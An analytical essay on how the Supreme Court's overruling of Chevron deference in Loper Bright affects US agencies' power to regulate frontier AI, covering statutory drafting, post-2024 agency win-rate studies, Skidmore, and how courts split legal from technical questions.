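Bullock thought AI governance might suffer more than other fields because the two main practical reasons for deference apply to it so strongly. Agencies can gather more technical knowledge than judges, and they can respond to change faster than Congress. AI is poorly understood even for a new technology, and models can develop abilities that nobody expected.

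Definitions in AI policy can also go out of date within months. A rule that defines frontier models by the computing power used to train them may soon miss equally capable models trained with less. Justice Sotomayor raised the general problem when the U.S. Supreme Court heard *Loper Bright*, saying that a definition given today "may not hold up to new facts". Paul Clement, representing the fishing companies, agreed that facts change but thought the statute still had one right answer, even when judges had to apply categories Congress wrote in 1996 to the broadband of 2023.

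Gorsuch saw an advantage in an agency being unable to reverse a court's reading of a statute. That finality could make AI harder to govern. If a court based its reading of "frontier model" on how developers built models at the time, the agency could not adopt a different reading when the methods changed. It would have to persuade a court that the old ruling did not cover the new facts, or ask Congress to amend the statute.

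Errors about AI may also be impossible to reverse. A regulator that has let a steelworks pollute too much can tighten the permit, although it cannot undo harm to people's health, but it cannot recall a dangerous model that people have already copied. Quinn warned that a judge's mistake about an export rule could let companies sell AI systems to China or Russia without a licence. But agencies make mistakes too, and under *Chevron* a court might have deferred to one that wrongly, though reasonably, concluded it had no power to act. The danger of irreversible harm therefore favours deference only when the agency wants to prevent that harm and the dispute is over whether its statute allows it to.

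### Forecasts and remedies from 2024

Writers on AI policy made most of their predictions within four months of the decision, when courts had issued few rulings under the new approach. Quinn was among the most alarmed. She expected poorly informed legislators to pass ambiguous AI laws, and judges unfamiliar with the technology to review the rules that followed. She proposed a dedicated AI agency with explicit but flexible powers, agreed definitions of basic terms, and incentives for judges to learn the basics of AI. She also wanted Congress to partly restore deference.

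Amon (2024), in *The End of Chevron Deference Risks Stifling AI Regulation* (Tech Policy Press), expected a more mixed effect. Other fields had decades of rules that relied on *Chevron*, while AI had few, so fewer existing AI rules were at risk. But agencies were then the main source of federal AI policy, and if they became cautious they might leave a "policy vacuum" at a critical time. Amon recommended that Congress delegate more explicitly and hire more people who understand technology. He also suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, an expert body that advised Congress until it lost its funding in 1995.

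Fergusson and Villegas Bravo (2024), of the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), described federal AI regulation as "in limbo" in *It's Time for Courts to Tackle AI Harms with Product Liability*. They wanted people harmed by AI products to sue the developers. In many such cases, a court weighs the risk from a defect against the cost of preventing it, and holds the developer liable if the precaution would have been worth its cost. These lawsuits would give a large role to the same judges whose lack of expertise worried Fergusson and Villegas Bravo. Lawsuits would also do less about catastrophic risk because they come after the harm, although the threat of damages may make developers more careful beforehand.

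*As technology races forward* (2024), a Brookings Institution commentary, took the bleakest view. It described agencies as the "first line of defense" against advanced AI and argued that the Court had in effect handed their decisions to the AI companies. Its author wanted Congress to act but doubted that a Congress unable to pass a budget would, and offered no other remedy. The commentary also blamed *West Virginia v. EPA*, and the EPIC authors blamed *Jarkesy* and *Corner Post*. Restoring Chevron deference would not undo any of those rulings, so it would repair only part of the damage these writers feared.

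### Restoring deference by statute

Congress could restore deference for every agency or only for some subjects. Within weeks of the decision, Senator Elizabeth Warren proposed restoring it for every agency, with a bill telling courts to accept agencies' reasonable readings of the law. The bill would also have created an advocate to help members of the public take part in rulemaking, according to ABA Journal's *Bill would restore Chevron deference doctrine, create advocate to help citizens participate*. *Restoring Congressional Authority Act*, a summary from Senator Wyden's office, describes another bill that would also write Chevron deference into law. Dan Greenberg of the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, objected in *New bill would restore agency deference and weaken Congress's authority* that Warren was trying to avoid her job as a legislator.

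Quinn thought a general restoration of Chevron deference was almost certain to fail, because conservatives had worked for years to end it. She saw a better chance for a law limited to a few subjects that bewilder most people, with AI at the top of the list. Bullock described a similar option, in which Congress tells courts to defer to a named agency on specified provisions of a statute. Either law might not get enough votes in Congress. It could also face a constitutional challenge, since Martinez told Kagan that Congress has no power to make courts defer on what a statute means.

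### Express delegation and respect for expertise

Congress can avoid that constitutional dispute by using delegated discretion, which *Loper Bright* left intact. As Bullock suggested, it could authorize the Department of Commerce to define "frontier model". Chafetz (2024), a law professor, told a House committee that July that Congress can still grant such discretion. The Senate *Post Chevron Working Group Report* (2025) includes a guide to deference, delegation and discretion that can help members and their staff with the drafting.

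This answers much of the harm argument for new statutes, but not for old ones, which agencies must use until Congress replaces them. It also doesn't close the gaps Kagan had in mind, because her hypothetical AI bill was already full of delegations. In Martinez's example, if a statute lets an agency pick red, blue or green, the agency chooses among them, but a court decides whether pink counts as red. Similarly, Congress could let an agency define "frontier model" without saying whether a company that modifies someone else's model is its "developer". A broader power to fill in details might cover that question, but courts would have to decide how far the power extends. In her dissent, Kagan recalled that Justice Scalia had supported *Chevron* partly because deciding whether to defer statute by statute had been a source of "uncertainty and litigation".

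The other reply is that judges can still learn from an agency's experts under *Skidmore*. Quinn worried that a technically sound explanation may not persuade someone new to the field. Kagan expected judges who had disagreed about what was ambiguous to disagree about how much respect an agency deserves. Even so, *Skidmore* respect narrows the gap with *Chevron*, because the agency's expertise can decide the matter when a judge finds two readings equally good. The agency now loses a case it would have won under *Chevron* when the judge considers the statute unclear and the agency's reading reasonable, but still slightly prefers another reading after considering the agency's argument.

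## The case that statutory wording matters more

Several administrative law scholars doubt that agencies will often lose cases because *Chevron* has ended. They think deference changes fewer outcomes than its supporters or critics expect, and that an agency's chances in court depend more on whether the statute gives it discretion.

Beermann, who had urged the Court to overrule *Chevron* fourteen years earlier, wrote in *Chevron Deference Is Dead, Long Live Deference* (2024) that its demise alone "may turn out to be much less important" than many people believe. Courts had often rejected agencies' readings while *Chevron* was law. He also expected judges to apply arbitrary-and-capricious review, another fairly lenient standard, to many of the disputes *Chevron* once covered. He was more concerned about how *Loper Bright* might combine with other recent decisions, such as those on major questions.

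### From ambiguity to delegation

*The Demise of Deference* (Merrill, 2024) describes a shift in the basis for deference from statutory ambiguity to delegation by Congress. Under *Chevron*, an agency could choose among reasonable readings of an unclear word. Now the judge asks whether the statute, on its best reading, gives the agency that choice. An agency keeps most of its freedom where Congress plainly left it the decision, but an unclear word alone no longer gives it an advantage.

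Merrill found little conclusive evidence that courts accepted significantly more agency readings under *Chevron* than they would have under another standard. The comparison is difficult because judges who already wanted to uphold an agency may have been more likely to invoke *Chevron*. According to a 2008 study that Merrill cites, the Supreme Court itself skipped *Chevron*'s two-step test in nearly three-quarters of the cases where it seemed to apply.

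Hickman and Wildermuth (2025), in *Harmonizing Delegation and Deference After Loper Bright*, propose that courts recognize delegated discretion by looking at how Congress words an agency's power to make rules. In a specific grant, Congress names the matter it wants the agency to settle. The Endangered Species Act, for example, requires an official to determine whether a species is endangered, using the best available data and a list of five possible causes. In a general grant, Congress lets the agency make whatever rules it thinks are necessary to carry out the statute. Some statutes combine the two.

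Under the proposal, a judge would interpret the statute independently when an agency relies on a general grant. If the grant is specific or combined, the judge would check only that the agency stayed within it and reasoned properly. Courts had treated these grants alike for decades, so agencies with only general powers would lose real authority. But specific grants are common, and a New York State Bar Association committee counted 550 of them in the federal tax code alone.

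### Two ways to ban an unsafe model

Suppose Congress is choosing between two clauses for an AI statute:

- "No developer may release an unsafe AI model."
- "No developer may release an AI model that the Secretary determines to be unsafe."

Either way, the statute also gives the Secretary of Commerce general power to make rules. After public comment, the Secretary issues a rule that treats a model as unsafe if it would substantially help someone build a biological weapon. A developer sues. It argues that a product is unsafe only if it injures people who use it as intended, as a faulty heater does, and that deliberate misuse doesn't count.

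If Congress had chosen the shorter clause, the Secretary would probably have won before 2024, because a court could easily have found "unsafe" unclear and the Secretary's reading reasonable. Today the court has to decide whether the best reading of "unsafe" covers deliberate misuse. It may give the Secretary's explanation *Skidmore* respect, and it will still be lenient in reviewing the finding that a model could help build a weapon. But if the court thinks the developer's reading is slightly better, the rule fails.

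The words "the Secretary determines" would give the Secretary a strong case under either approach. Justice Stevens wrote in *Chevron* that when Congress expressly leaves a gap for an agency to fill, the agency's regulation stands unless it is "arbitrary, capricious, or manifestly contrary to the statute". Under *Loper Bright*, the judge interprets the clause independently, but would probably conclude that Congress gave the decision to the Secretary. The judge then sets the limits of that power and checks the Secretary's reasoning. The U.S. Supreme Court cited a similar clause as an example of delegated discretion. It comes from a water pollution statute that applies when discharges would do certain harm "in the judgment of" the EPA's head.

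The Secretary's discretion would still have limits. The Secretary could not ban a model for its political slant, because that has nothing to do with safety. The clause also does not let the Secretary decide what "release" means. It might mean only publishing a model's weights, the numbers that anyone could then copy to run it, or it might also include offering the model through a website.

In *Loper Bright as Jurisprudence*, Desai (2025) distinguishes vague words from ambiguous ones. "Unsafe" is vague because it has no sharp boundary, while "release" is ambiguous because it has two distinct meanings. Desai expects courts to find delegated discretion more readily in vague words. A drafter who wanted the Secretary to settle the meaning of both words would need to say so for each.

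The comparison shows that wording matters more than it did under *Chevron*. An agency with the shorter clause used to do almost as well as one with the longer clause, but now it may do much worse. The end of deference therefore matters mainly for statutes that leave out words like "the Secretary determines". Those words also let the Secretary revise the rule as models change, without being tied to a court's reading of "unsafe".

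Real cases show a similar pattern. The Department of Labor raised the minimum salary at which certain white-collar workers lose their right to overtime pay, from $455 to $684 a week. As Desai notes, a trial court upheld the rule under *Chevron*, and after *Loper Bright* an appeals court upheld it as an exercise of discretion that Congress had delegated. Another appeals court considered a statute under which the Federal Communications Commission "shall determine" whether certain rules remain necessary in the public interest. According to Americans for Prosperity Foundation, the court insisted on enforcing the limits of the Commission's authority but rejected a challenge to its narrow definition of a "market".

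### How much a symbolic decision can change

Desai goes further than Merrill and reads *Loper Bright* as an expressive act. In his view, the justices were mainly stating the principle that courts have the final word on the law, and they did little to change what agencies may do. He points out that the majority did not criticize any agency interpretation or decide whether the herring fishing rule in the case was lawful. It also protected forty years of earlier rulings that it could have opened to new lawsuits. Whatever the justices intended, Desai expects the decision's effect to be limited because judges still know less than agencies about technical subjects.

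Coglianese and Walters (2025), in *Loper Bright's Rorschach Test Inside a Crystal Ball*, doubt that anyone can yet predict the effect of overruling *Chevron*. They compare government to a game in which agencies, courts, Congress, presidents, interest groups and voters keep adjusting to one another. *Chevron* gave the game some stability. Without it, agencies may become more cautious, or their lawyers may gain influence over their policy experts, or neither may happen. The 2024 election makes the effect even harder to isolate. If agencies now write fewer rules, the reason may be the new administration's priorities rather than the loss of *Chevron*.

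Desai thinks the decision's direct effects will probably be small because it is mainly symbolic. He accepts that it could have indirect effects, and he warns that overreacting to it could do more damage than the decision itself. Coglianese and Walters leave open whether it will bring real legal change, but they think that if its effects are large, much of the impact will come from its symbolism. In a later post, they noted that the administration was citing the decision to support dramatic policy changes made without the regular procedure. This is some evidence for their view, because it suggests that officials can act on what they take a decision to mean before any court has applied it. But they also acknowledged that the decision might be "justificatory cover" for changes the administration wanted anyway.

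They also have no agreed standard for what counts as a small effect. Sohoni (2025), in *Chevron's Legacy*, quotes a rough guess by Cass Sunstein, who would be surprised if the rate at which courts strike down agency actions rose by only three or four percent, and shocked if it rose by thirty or forty. Much of the disagreement could therefore remain even if everyone accepted the same figures.

### When no statute mentions AI

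Few federal statutes mention AI models. An agency that wants to ban unsafe models may therefore have no statutory clause to rely on, and *Chevron* could not have provided one, since it applied only to statutes the agency already administered. The lack of a statute may stop the agency before any court considers how much deference to give it.

Dean Ball, who writes about AI policy, made an early version of this argument in July 2024, in Hyperdimensional's *What Overruling Chevron Means for AI*. He thought the ruling's effects would take years to appear and might be smaller than some forecast, partly because the Supreme Court had not relied on *Chevron* since 2016. He expected agencies to keep applying older statutes to AI in their own fields, such as self-driving cars and medical devices, though with more difficulty.

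Ball's main example for frontier AI was a reporting rule in President Biden's executive order. Companies that trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations had to tell the Department of Commerce about the training and their safety practices. The order relied on the Defense Production Act, which Ball thought clearly allowed the rule, so deference would not have mattered. He was more worried about what officials might do informally. If the Department emailed a company to suggest delaying a release, only that company could sue, and Ball was not sure on what grounds.

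Deference still matters without AI statutes. The lack of a statute is the main obstacle to a large new power, such as licensing frontier models, but the end of deference may stop an agency from taking smaller steps under old statutes.

Caputo (2026) is much more worried about the Supreme Court's retreat from deference. He sees it as part of an effort to shrink government to a size that courts can understand, and argues that this sacrifices capability just when government needs more of it to manage the risks of AI. Because his argument concerns the Court's wider effort to limit agencies, it is compatible with the view that the end of *Chevron* contributed only a little to this loss, and that better statutes could restore some of what agencies have lost.

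### Whether the wording binds judges

This argument depends on judges finding a delegation when Congress writes one. But judges decide whether a statute delegates a choice, so a judge who dislikes a rule may find that the statute doesn't. *Loper Bright* supports this worry, because in it Chief Justice Roberts cited the law professor Louis Jaffe, who thought courts should decide "as a 'question of law'" whether an agency has discretion.

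Congress has no fixed formula for delegating a choice to an agency. Sohoni points out that none of the statutes the Court gave as examples uses "magic words". She expects supporters and opponents of agency power to argue for opposing readings of *Loper Bright*. Opponents will argue that overruling *Chevron* must have meant something, and so resist any reading of delegation that brings back the old results. Merrill likewise thinks the outcome probably depends more on "the attitude of the judges" than on the rule they apply. Gluck argues that the Supreme Court has no coherent theory of how to interpret statutes and is more willing to impose its own policy values than *Loper Bright* suggests.

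Scholars are still proposing tests to limit courts' freedom to decide when an imprecise word implies a delegation. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Can There Still Be "Implicit Delegation After Loper Bright"?* describes one by a professor named Stephenson, which would rely on case law from before *Chevron*. Until the Supreme Court adopts such a test, lower courts may treat similar words differently.

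The herring statute shows how far judges can differ. It allows measures that "are determined to be necessary and appropriate", which Desai calls the epitome of language that delegates discretion. Judge Smith relied on that phrase to uphold the rule, while Judge Walker had earlier read the same statute against the agency. Desai suspects the readings differed partly because of policy concerns, with one side giving more weight to the agency's lack of money and the other to the cost for small businesses.

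A judge could do something similar with the clause on models that "the Secretary determines to be unsafe", accepting that the Secretary has discretion but holding that it covers only dangers from ordinary use. The rule on biological weapons would then exceed the delegation, and the developer would win with the same argument about "unsafe" that it could have made under the shorter clause.

This objection weakens the claim that careful drafting can protect an agency, but it does not show that *Chevron* protected agencies much better. Walker reached his conclusion while *Chevron* was still law, by finding the statute clear enough to reject the agency's reading at the first step. Judges could follow their own preferences under both approaches.

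Wording can still make some readings much harder to defend. If Congress added that the Secretary may consider "deliberate misuse that could cause mass casualties", a judge could hardly limit the clause to ordinary use. If wording constrains judges, agencies should also win more often under statutes that expressly give them a choice, and researchers can test this against court records. But to draft a clause like the one on misuse, Congress has to know in advance which dangers it wants the Secretary to address, and Justice Kagan doubted that it could see that far ahead on AI.

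## How agencies have fared in court since 2024

Researchers have begun to count how often agencies win in court without Chevron deference. Most report a win rate, the share of cases in which the court accepts the agency's reading of the statute, whether or not the whole rule survives. Their studies also allow a rough test of the claim that statutory wording matters more than deference. None of the figures is specific to AI, so they bear on AI rules only by analogy.

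### The first fourteen months

The most detailed breakdown comes from Goodwin and Holm's study for the Center for Progressive Reform. They examined 91 lower-court cases from the fourteen months after *Loper Bright* in which the court applied some part of the new approach. Agencies won 52 of them, or 57 percent. Goodwin and Holm compared this with law professors Kent Barnett and Christopher Walker's 2017 study of 1,327 appeals-court cases from 2003 to 2013. In that study, agencies won 77.4 percent of cases when the court applied *Chevron* and 56 percent when it applied *Skidmore*.

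This suggests a fall of about twenty percentage points, but the real fall is probably smaller because, as Merrill points out, judges may have invoked *Chevron* more readily when they already agreed with the agency. *Deference Realities* (Stiglitz 2026) gives Barnett and Walker's overall figure as 71 percent, which is a fairer baseline because Goodwin and Holm also counted cases regardless of how the court reached its answer. The gap is then fourteen points, and with only 91 cases, chance alone could shift the win rate by up to ten points in either direction.

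Goodwin and Holm also sorted the cases by how the court settled the question.

| How the court settled the question | Cases | Agency won |
|---|---|---|
| Followed an earlier ruling made under *Chevron* | 5 | 5 |
| Found the statute unambiguous | 19 | 4 |
| Found that Congress had delegated discretion | 18 | 16 |
| Chose the best reading, using *Skidmore* factors | 15 | 8 |
| Chose the best reading, without *Skidmore* | 34 | 19 |
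| All cases | 91 | 52 |

The pattern fits the view that statutory wording matters. Agencies won 89 percent of the cases in which the court found delegated discretion, but only 21 percent of those in which it found the statute unambiguous (the study prints 19 percent, but 4 out of 19 is 21 percent). Excluding the delegation cases and the five that followed earlier rulings, agencies won 31 of 68, or 46 percent. So agencies that had to show their reading was the correct one lost slightly more often than they won.

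However, the categories come from the judges' opinions, not the statutes, and judges have some freedom in choosing between them. Goodwin and Holm list several terms, including "crime of child abuse", that a court could arguably have read as giving the agency discretion but did not. To show that wording decides cases, a researcher would need to sort the statutes by wording before looking at who won.

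### New rules and everyday decisions

Craig (2025), in *The Impact of Loper Bright v. Raimondo*, found much heavier losses for new rules. The study covers the first six months after *Loper Bright* and includes all 111 appeals-court decisions that cited the case and 121 trial-court decisions that discussed it in some depth. In direct challenges to a new rule, courts fully upheld the rule 6 times and suspended it, set it aside or sent it back 31 times (84 percent).

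Agencies did far better with their orders, which include permits, enforcement actions and rulings on individual claims. Courts upheld 54 orders and rejected all or part of 22, a success rate of 71 percent. Across all civil cases, including those about rules, the government won 62.8 percent of the time.

For AI, the figure for new rules matters most, since almost any binding rule on frontier models would be new. But 84 percent overstates how often courts finally rejected a rule. By Craig's tally, 16 of the 31 rulings against agencies only suspended a rule while the lawsuit went on. At least six of those 16 concerned new federal rules on gender identity in schools and health care, which opponents challenged in several courts at once. In another of the 31, the trial judge had sided with the agency, and an appeals court only told the judge to reconsider without *Chevron*. Excluding the temporary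 suspensions, agencies still lost 15 of 21 cases, or 71 percent.

Craig and the Center for Progressive Reform also measured different things. Craig recorded what happened to the rule, while Goodwin and Holm recorded whether the court accepted the agency's reading of the statute. If a court accepts the reading but throws out the rule because the agency explained it badly, Goodwin and Holm count a win and Craig counts a loss. Several of the rules on Craig's list failed arbitrary-and-capricious review, which *Loper Bright* did not change, and Craig thinks many would have been vulnerable anyway.

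Even so, the difference between rules and orders is large. Craig's explanation is that orders mostly apply a statute in familiar ways, while rules are more likely to take it in a new direction. Courts questioned the agency's basic authority in eighteen of the rule cases and only five of the order cases. They also seemed reluctant to upset arrangements that people had come to rely on, such as the Federal Communications Commission's treatment of mobile phone users as residential telephone customers. Craig warns that if courts keep preferring established practices to new ones, agencies' ability to use old statutes for new problems "may all but disappear". That would seriously hinder AI regulation, although the warning is based on 37 rulings from six months.

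One order in the same study survived even though the statute did not mention the power the agency had used. The Federal Communications Commission had revoked a Chinese company's permission to offer telecommunications services, on national security grounds. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, held that the power to grant permission implied a power to withdraw it. If Congress let an agency license frontier models, the agency could make a similar argument for withdrawing a licence.

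### Evidence that little has changed

Stiglitz looked for the effect of deference over a much longer period. He trained a language model to search about 500,000 published Supreme Court and appeals court decisions since 1875 for those that involve an agency's reading of a statute, and it found roughly 28,000. Law students read hundreds of these cases and recorded who won, and he used their answers to train a model that classified the rest. In the appeals courts, agencies won about 60 percent of the time in all three periods he compared: up to 1937, from 1937 until *Chevron*, and under *Chevron*.

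Such long averages mix different statutes, agencies and judges. Stiglitz therefore also compared cases from shorter periods on either side of *Chevron*, from five to forty years, sometimes looking at the same judges or agencies before and after. In all but one of these comparisons for the appeals courts, he could rule out an effect as large as five percentage points, about the usual difference between two randomly chosen appeals courts. He suspects that judges with little time and no technical staff tend to side with agencies under any doctrine, and that a judge who cares strongly about a case can usually find a way around the doctrine.

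Older figures from Peter Schuck and Donald Elliott, which Stiglitz cites, also suggest that *Chevron* had little lasting effect on how often appeals courts affirmed agencies. The courts did so 55 percent of the time in 1965 and 76 percent in 1984, the year of *Chevron*. The rate reached 81 percent in 1985 but was back to 76 percent by 1988.

Stiglitz's data end before *Loper Bright*, so they cannot show what happens when courts stop deferring. But if agencies gained so little after *Chevron*, its overruling may not be the main reason for the drop that Goodwin and Holm found. The courts, the agencies and the statutes in dispute have all changed since Barnett and Walker's sample ended in 2013.

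Government lawyers also report little change. Lindsay Clayton of the Justice Department told a tax conference in January 2026 that agency win rates had held steady at around 60 percent, according to *Loper Bright Has Not Yet Led to an Anti-Reg 'Tsunami'* (Shaw, 2026). The department defends agencies in court, so its lawyers see many cases but also have a reason to play down their losses. The article does not say which cases the figure covers. A steady 60 percent is hard to reconcile with Barnett and Walker's 71 percent, unless the department counts different cases.

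A student thesis at Ohio State University, *How the Overturning of Chevron Affected Government Agencies* (2025), even found that agencies' win rate rose by 8.5 percent after the decision, based on 173 federal cases from before and after it. The largest group, 45 cases, came from the Board of Immigration Appeals, whose win rate rose by 14.6 percent. With so few cases on each side of the decision, chance could easily explain the rise. Immigration appeals are also a poor guide to how a new AI rule would fare in court, because they usually concern how existing law applies to one person. A sample with many of them will tend to look like Craig's results for orders.

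### How caution can hide a change

Stiglitz uses a simple model to show how an agency's caution can hide part of a change in deference. Each reading of a statute has a score from 0 (the safest) to 1 (the boldest), and judges' limits are spread evenly over that range. A judge accepts any reading below his or her limit, so a reading with a score of x wins with probability 1 − x. The agency maximizes x(1 − x), the reading's boldness multiplied by its chance of winning. The best choice is 0.5, which wins half the time.

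Suppose deference makes every judge accept readings that are up to 0.2 bolder. The agency maximizes x(1.2 − x), so it picks 0.6 and wins 60 percent of its cases. If deference ends and the agency keeps the same reading, its win rate falls to 40 percent. If it instead picks 0.5, its win rate falls only to 50 percent. Researchers would record a ten-point drop in the win rate and miss the bolder rule that the agency gave up.

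A little evidence suggests that agencies have adapted. Shamik Trivedi, a Treasury lawyer, told the same tax conference that his department now sets out its legal authority at the start of a new rule. He added that the goal had always been to stay within the statute, so the Treasury may have changed how it presents its rules more than their content.

Challengers may also adapt. Under *Chevron*, a company might not have sued over a modest rule that a court was almost certain to uphold. If companies now challenge such rules and agencies win most of the cases, the win rate might not fall even though agencies spend more time in court. Stiglitz tested how much disputes that never reached a court could distort his results for the change in 1937. If these made up a quarter of disputes before that year and 40 percent after it, the true effect could be anywhere from a fall of 14 points to a rise of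 11.

A win rate also does not show whether the courts were right. In his reply to Goodwin and Holm for the Americans for Prosperity Foundation, Mulvey takes the drop to 57 percent as a sign that *Chevron* had encouraged agencies to exceed their powers, while Goodwin regards the new approach as "anti-democratic". Settling this disagreement would require judging whether the agency's reading was correct in each case. Win rates give every case the same weight, so a ruling against a national licensing system for AI would count the same as a ruling on one person's deportation.

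### Disagreement over *Skidmore*

A year after *Loper Bright*, appeals courts were applying *Skidmore* in different ways, according to Bloomberg Law's *Appeals Courts Wrestling With Agency Leeway After Chevron's End* (2025). The Ninth Circuit gave agencies the most deference. In *Lopez v. Garland* (2024), it held that the Board of Immigration Appeals was "entitled to" deference in deciding which thefts are serious enough to put someone at risk of deportation. Michael Kagan, a law professor, objected that the judges had accepted the board's reading without working out the best one themselves. The full court declined to rehear the case.

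The Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and nearby states, followed *Lopez* in April 2025. That January, it had overturned a trial judge's decision because the judge had not considered whether the Bureau of Prisons' reading of a sentencing law was persuasive. The Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, doubted that *Skidmore* still has any use. Judge Elrod reasoned that a court needs no deference to adopt an agency's reading if it is the best one, and must reject it if it is not. This reasoning is logically sound, but it assumes the judge can already tell which reading is best. On a technical subject, the judge may need the agency's explanation to do so.

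These differences could affect an AI rule. Eric Bolinder, who represented fishing companies in an earlier stage of *Loper Bright*, thinks *Skidmore* applies only to a reading that the agency adopted when Congress passed the law and has kept since. On that view, *Skidmore* would not help an agency that applied a decades-old statute to frontier models. Courts would be more likely to give weight to an agency's expertise in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California and several leading AI developers.

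So far, though, *Skidmore* seems to have made little difference to who wins. In Goodwin and Holm's study, agencies won 53 percent of the cases where the court used *Skidmore* factors to find the best reading and 56 percent of those where it did not. A few courts held the factors against the agency, for example because it had departed from its earlier practice. Mulvey adds that most courts have not followed the Ninth Circuit.

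### An old gun law and a new product

The Supreme Court has shown that an agency can apply an old statute to a new product and win without deference. In March 2025, in *Bondi v. VanDerStok*, it upheld a federal rule that applied the Gun Control Act of 1968 to the kits and unfinished parts that people use to assemble ghost guns at home. The challengers had attacked the rule as a whole, so the Court did not have to decide whether it covered every kit on the market.

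The agency's own views still played a part. Bolinder told Bloomberg Law that the justices used *Skidmore* in the case without citing it. According to Mulvey, they relied on the older principle that a long and consistent official practice is evidence of what a statute means.

The ruling counts against Craig's fear that old statutes will become useless for new problems. But a gun kit is close to what Congress was regulating in 1968, and the agency had decades of experience with firearms. A frontier model is harder to match to anything in the Federal Trade Commission Act or the Defense Production Act, and agencies have no comparable history of applying those statutes to such models.

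### The sentencing case still to be decided

The pending case on the federal sentencing guidelines may clarify how far the Supreme Court's rejection of deference reaches. Bloomberg Government's *Justices to Consider Deference Courts Owe to Sentencing Guidance* (2026) reported that Kendrick Beaird, who had a gun despite earlier felony convictions, faced a higher sentencing range because its magazine held 17 rounds. The guidelines raise the range for a "large capacity magazine", and Beaird argues that the U.S. Sentencing Commission's commentary stretched the guideline beyond its text. *SCOTUS to Decide Effect of Kisor on Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) explains that *Stinson v. United States* (1993) requires courts to follow the commentary unless it is inconsistent with the guideline.

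The Court agreed in April 2026 to decide whether *Stinson* is still correct and heard argument on 13 October. The federal government took Beaird's side, so the Court appointed a private lawyer to defend *Stinson*. The Supreme Court's docket, *Kendrick Jarrell Beaird, Petitioner v. United States* (2025), listed no decision as of 2 December 2026.

At argument, the justices seemed more receptive to deference than *Loper Bright* might suggest. Law360's *Justices Wary Of Weakening Sentencing Commentary* reported that they appeared sceptical of ending it, and that some worried thousands of defendants would ask courts to reconsider their sentences. Balls & Strikes' *Neil Seems Gorsuch Distressed That No One Wants To Overhaul Criminal Sentencing* (2026), a critical commentary, concluded that the conservative justices had found a kind of deference they could tolerate.

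Keeping *Stinson* would not bring back *Chevron*, because the commentary explains the Commission's own guidelines, not a statute. It could still matter for AI if the Court keeps *Stinson* on the ground that Congress expressly authorized the Commission to issue such commentary. Congress might then be able to let an AI agency issue explanations of its own rules that courts would have to follow, and the agency could revise them as models changed.

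## Judges and technical questions about AI

Without Chevron deference, an agency's technical knowledge matters most in court when the judge treats a dispute as one of fact or policy. Many disputes over AI rules will also involve the meaning of the statute, so the two sides will argue about which parts are questions of law.

### Sorting four disputes

Suppose Congress requires developers to test "frontier models" before release and puts an agency in charge. Three of the disputes below could arise under that statute. The dispute about an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks with little supervision, could arise under existing medical device law.

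| Dispute | What the court decides for itself | Where the agency has latitude |
|---|---|---|
| Is a fine-tuned copy a new "model"? | What makes something a new model | How much the extra training changed this copy |
| Is a medical AI agent a "device"? | Whether the word covers such software | What the agent does and how it could harm patients |
| Where should a computing threshold sit? | Whether the statute lets the agency set one | The number |
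| Is a test for biological-weapons help reliable? | What kind of proof the statute requires | Whether the test provides it |

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on new data. Suppose the statute covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and a company takes a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26 and fine-tunes it with another 10^24. If the original training counts, the total is 1.21 × 10^26 and the company must test its copy. If only the added training counts, the total is one percent of the threshold and the statute doesn't cover the copy. The agency's engineers can estimate both figures, but the court decides which one the statute means.

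A recent drug case suggests how a court might interpret a technical statute while leaving most of the science to the agency. Justice Kagan had doubted that judges could say when a chain of amino acids is a "protein", and in September 2025 a federal judge in Indiana faced a similar problem in a suit by the drug company Eli Lilly. According to *Healthcare Law in the First Year After Loper Bright*, an essay published by the Yale Journal on Regulation, the judge held that the meaning of the statutory word "analogous" was for the court to decide. Whether a product was "similar or comparable to" a protein, however, was a scientific fact for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to decide.

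A court's definition of "new model" determines how much the agency gets to decide. If the court held that a new model is one with substantially different capabilities, the agency would decide which fine-tuned copies qualify. If the court instead held that any change to a model's weights makes a new model, every fine-tuned copy would count, and the agency's knowledge of capabilities would be irrelevant. A judge choosing between these definitions needs some idea of what fine-tuning does.

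The dispute over the agent is more purely legal. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule treating laboratory-developed tests, which a single laboratory designs, makes and uses, as medical devices. The agency was worried that faulty results had led some patients to get unnecessary care and others to go without treatment they needed. A federal judge struck down the rule in 2025, holding that the plain language of the statute did not cover the tests, and the government did not appeal. The Yale essay suggests that a court might well have upheld the rule under *Chevron*, because the statute defines "device" broadly. Under the judge's reading, evidence of harm could not justify the rule, just as proof that an AI agent gives dangerous medical advice would not make the agent a "device".

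The computing threshold is a policy choice if Congress leaves the number to the agency. A lower threshold covers more models and costs developers more, and a judge cannot determine from the statute's text whether 10^25 or 10^26 is right. The court would apply only arbitrary-and-capricious review to the agency's choice. If developers showed during the comment period that training computation no longer predicted dangerous capabilities, the agency would have to respond to that evidence.

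Whether a test reliably measures how much an AI model would help someone make a biological weapon is mainly a question of fact. An agency might compare how well novices perform laboratory tasks with and without the model's help, and infer from the difference how much it would help an attacker. Quinn worried about judges facing questions that combine two technical fields, such as how to regulate AlphaFold2, an AI system that predicts the structure of proteins. But *When Is Expertise-Based Deference Warranted?* (Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program, 2025) explains that courts remain especially deferential to agencies' scientific findings. A judge could therefore uphold the agency's test without being convinced that it was the best one.

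### *Seven County* and scientific judgment

The Supreme Court gave the fullest recent guidance on this division in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025. Seven counties in Utah wanted to build an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a remote basin. Under the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, the federal board that approves railways had to publish a "detailed" statement of the project's environmental effects. Its statement ran to more than 3,600 pages but did not fully analyse the extra drilling and refining that the railway might encourage. An appeals court threw out the board's approval partly for this reason.

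All eight justices who took part voted to reverse. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for five of them, said that the meaning of "detailed" is a question of law for the court. But he said the details a particular report needs are mostly a question of fact, and the agency is better placed to judge what information is useful to its own decision. The agency must also predict the likely effects and judge whether they are "significant" and whether an alternative is "feasible". Kavanaugh wrote that courts must be at their "most deferential" when reviewing such predictions and scientific judgments, and should not "micromanage" agency choices that fall within "a broad zone of reasonableness".

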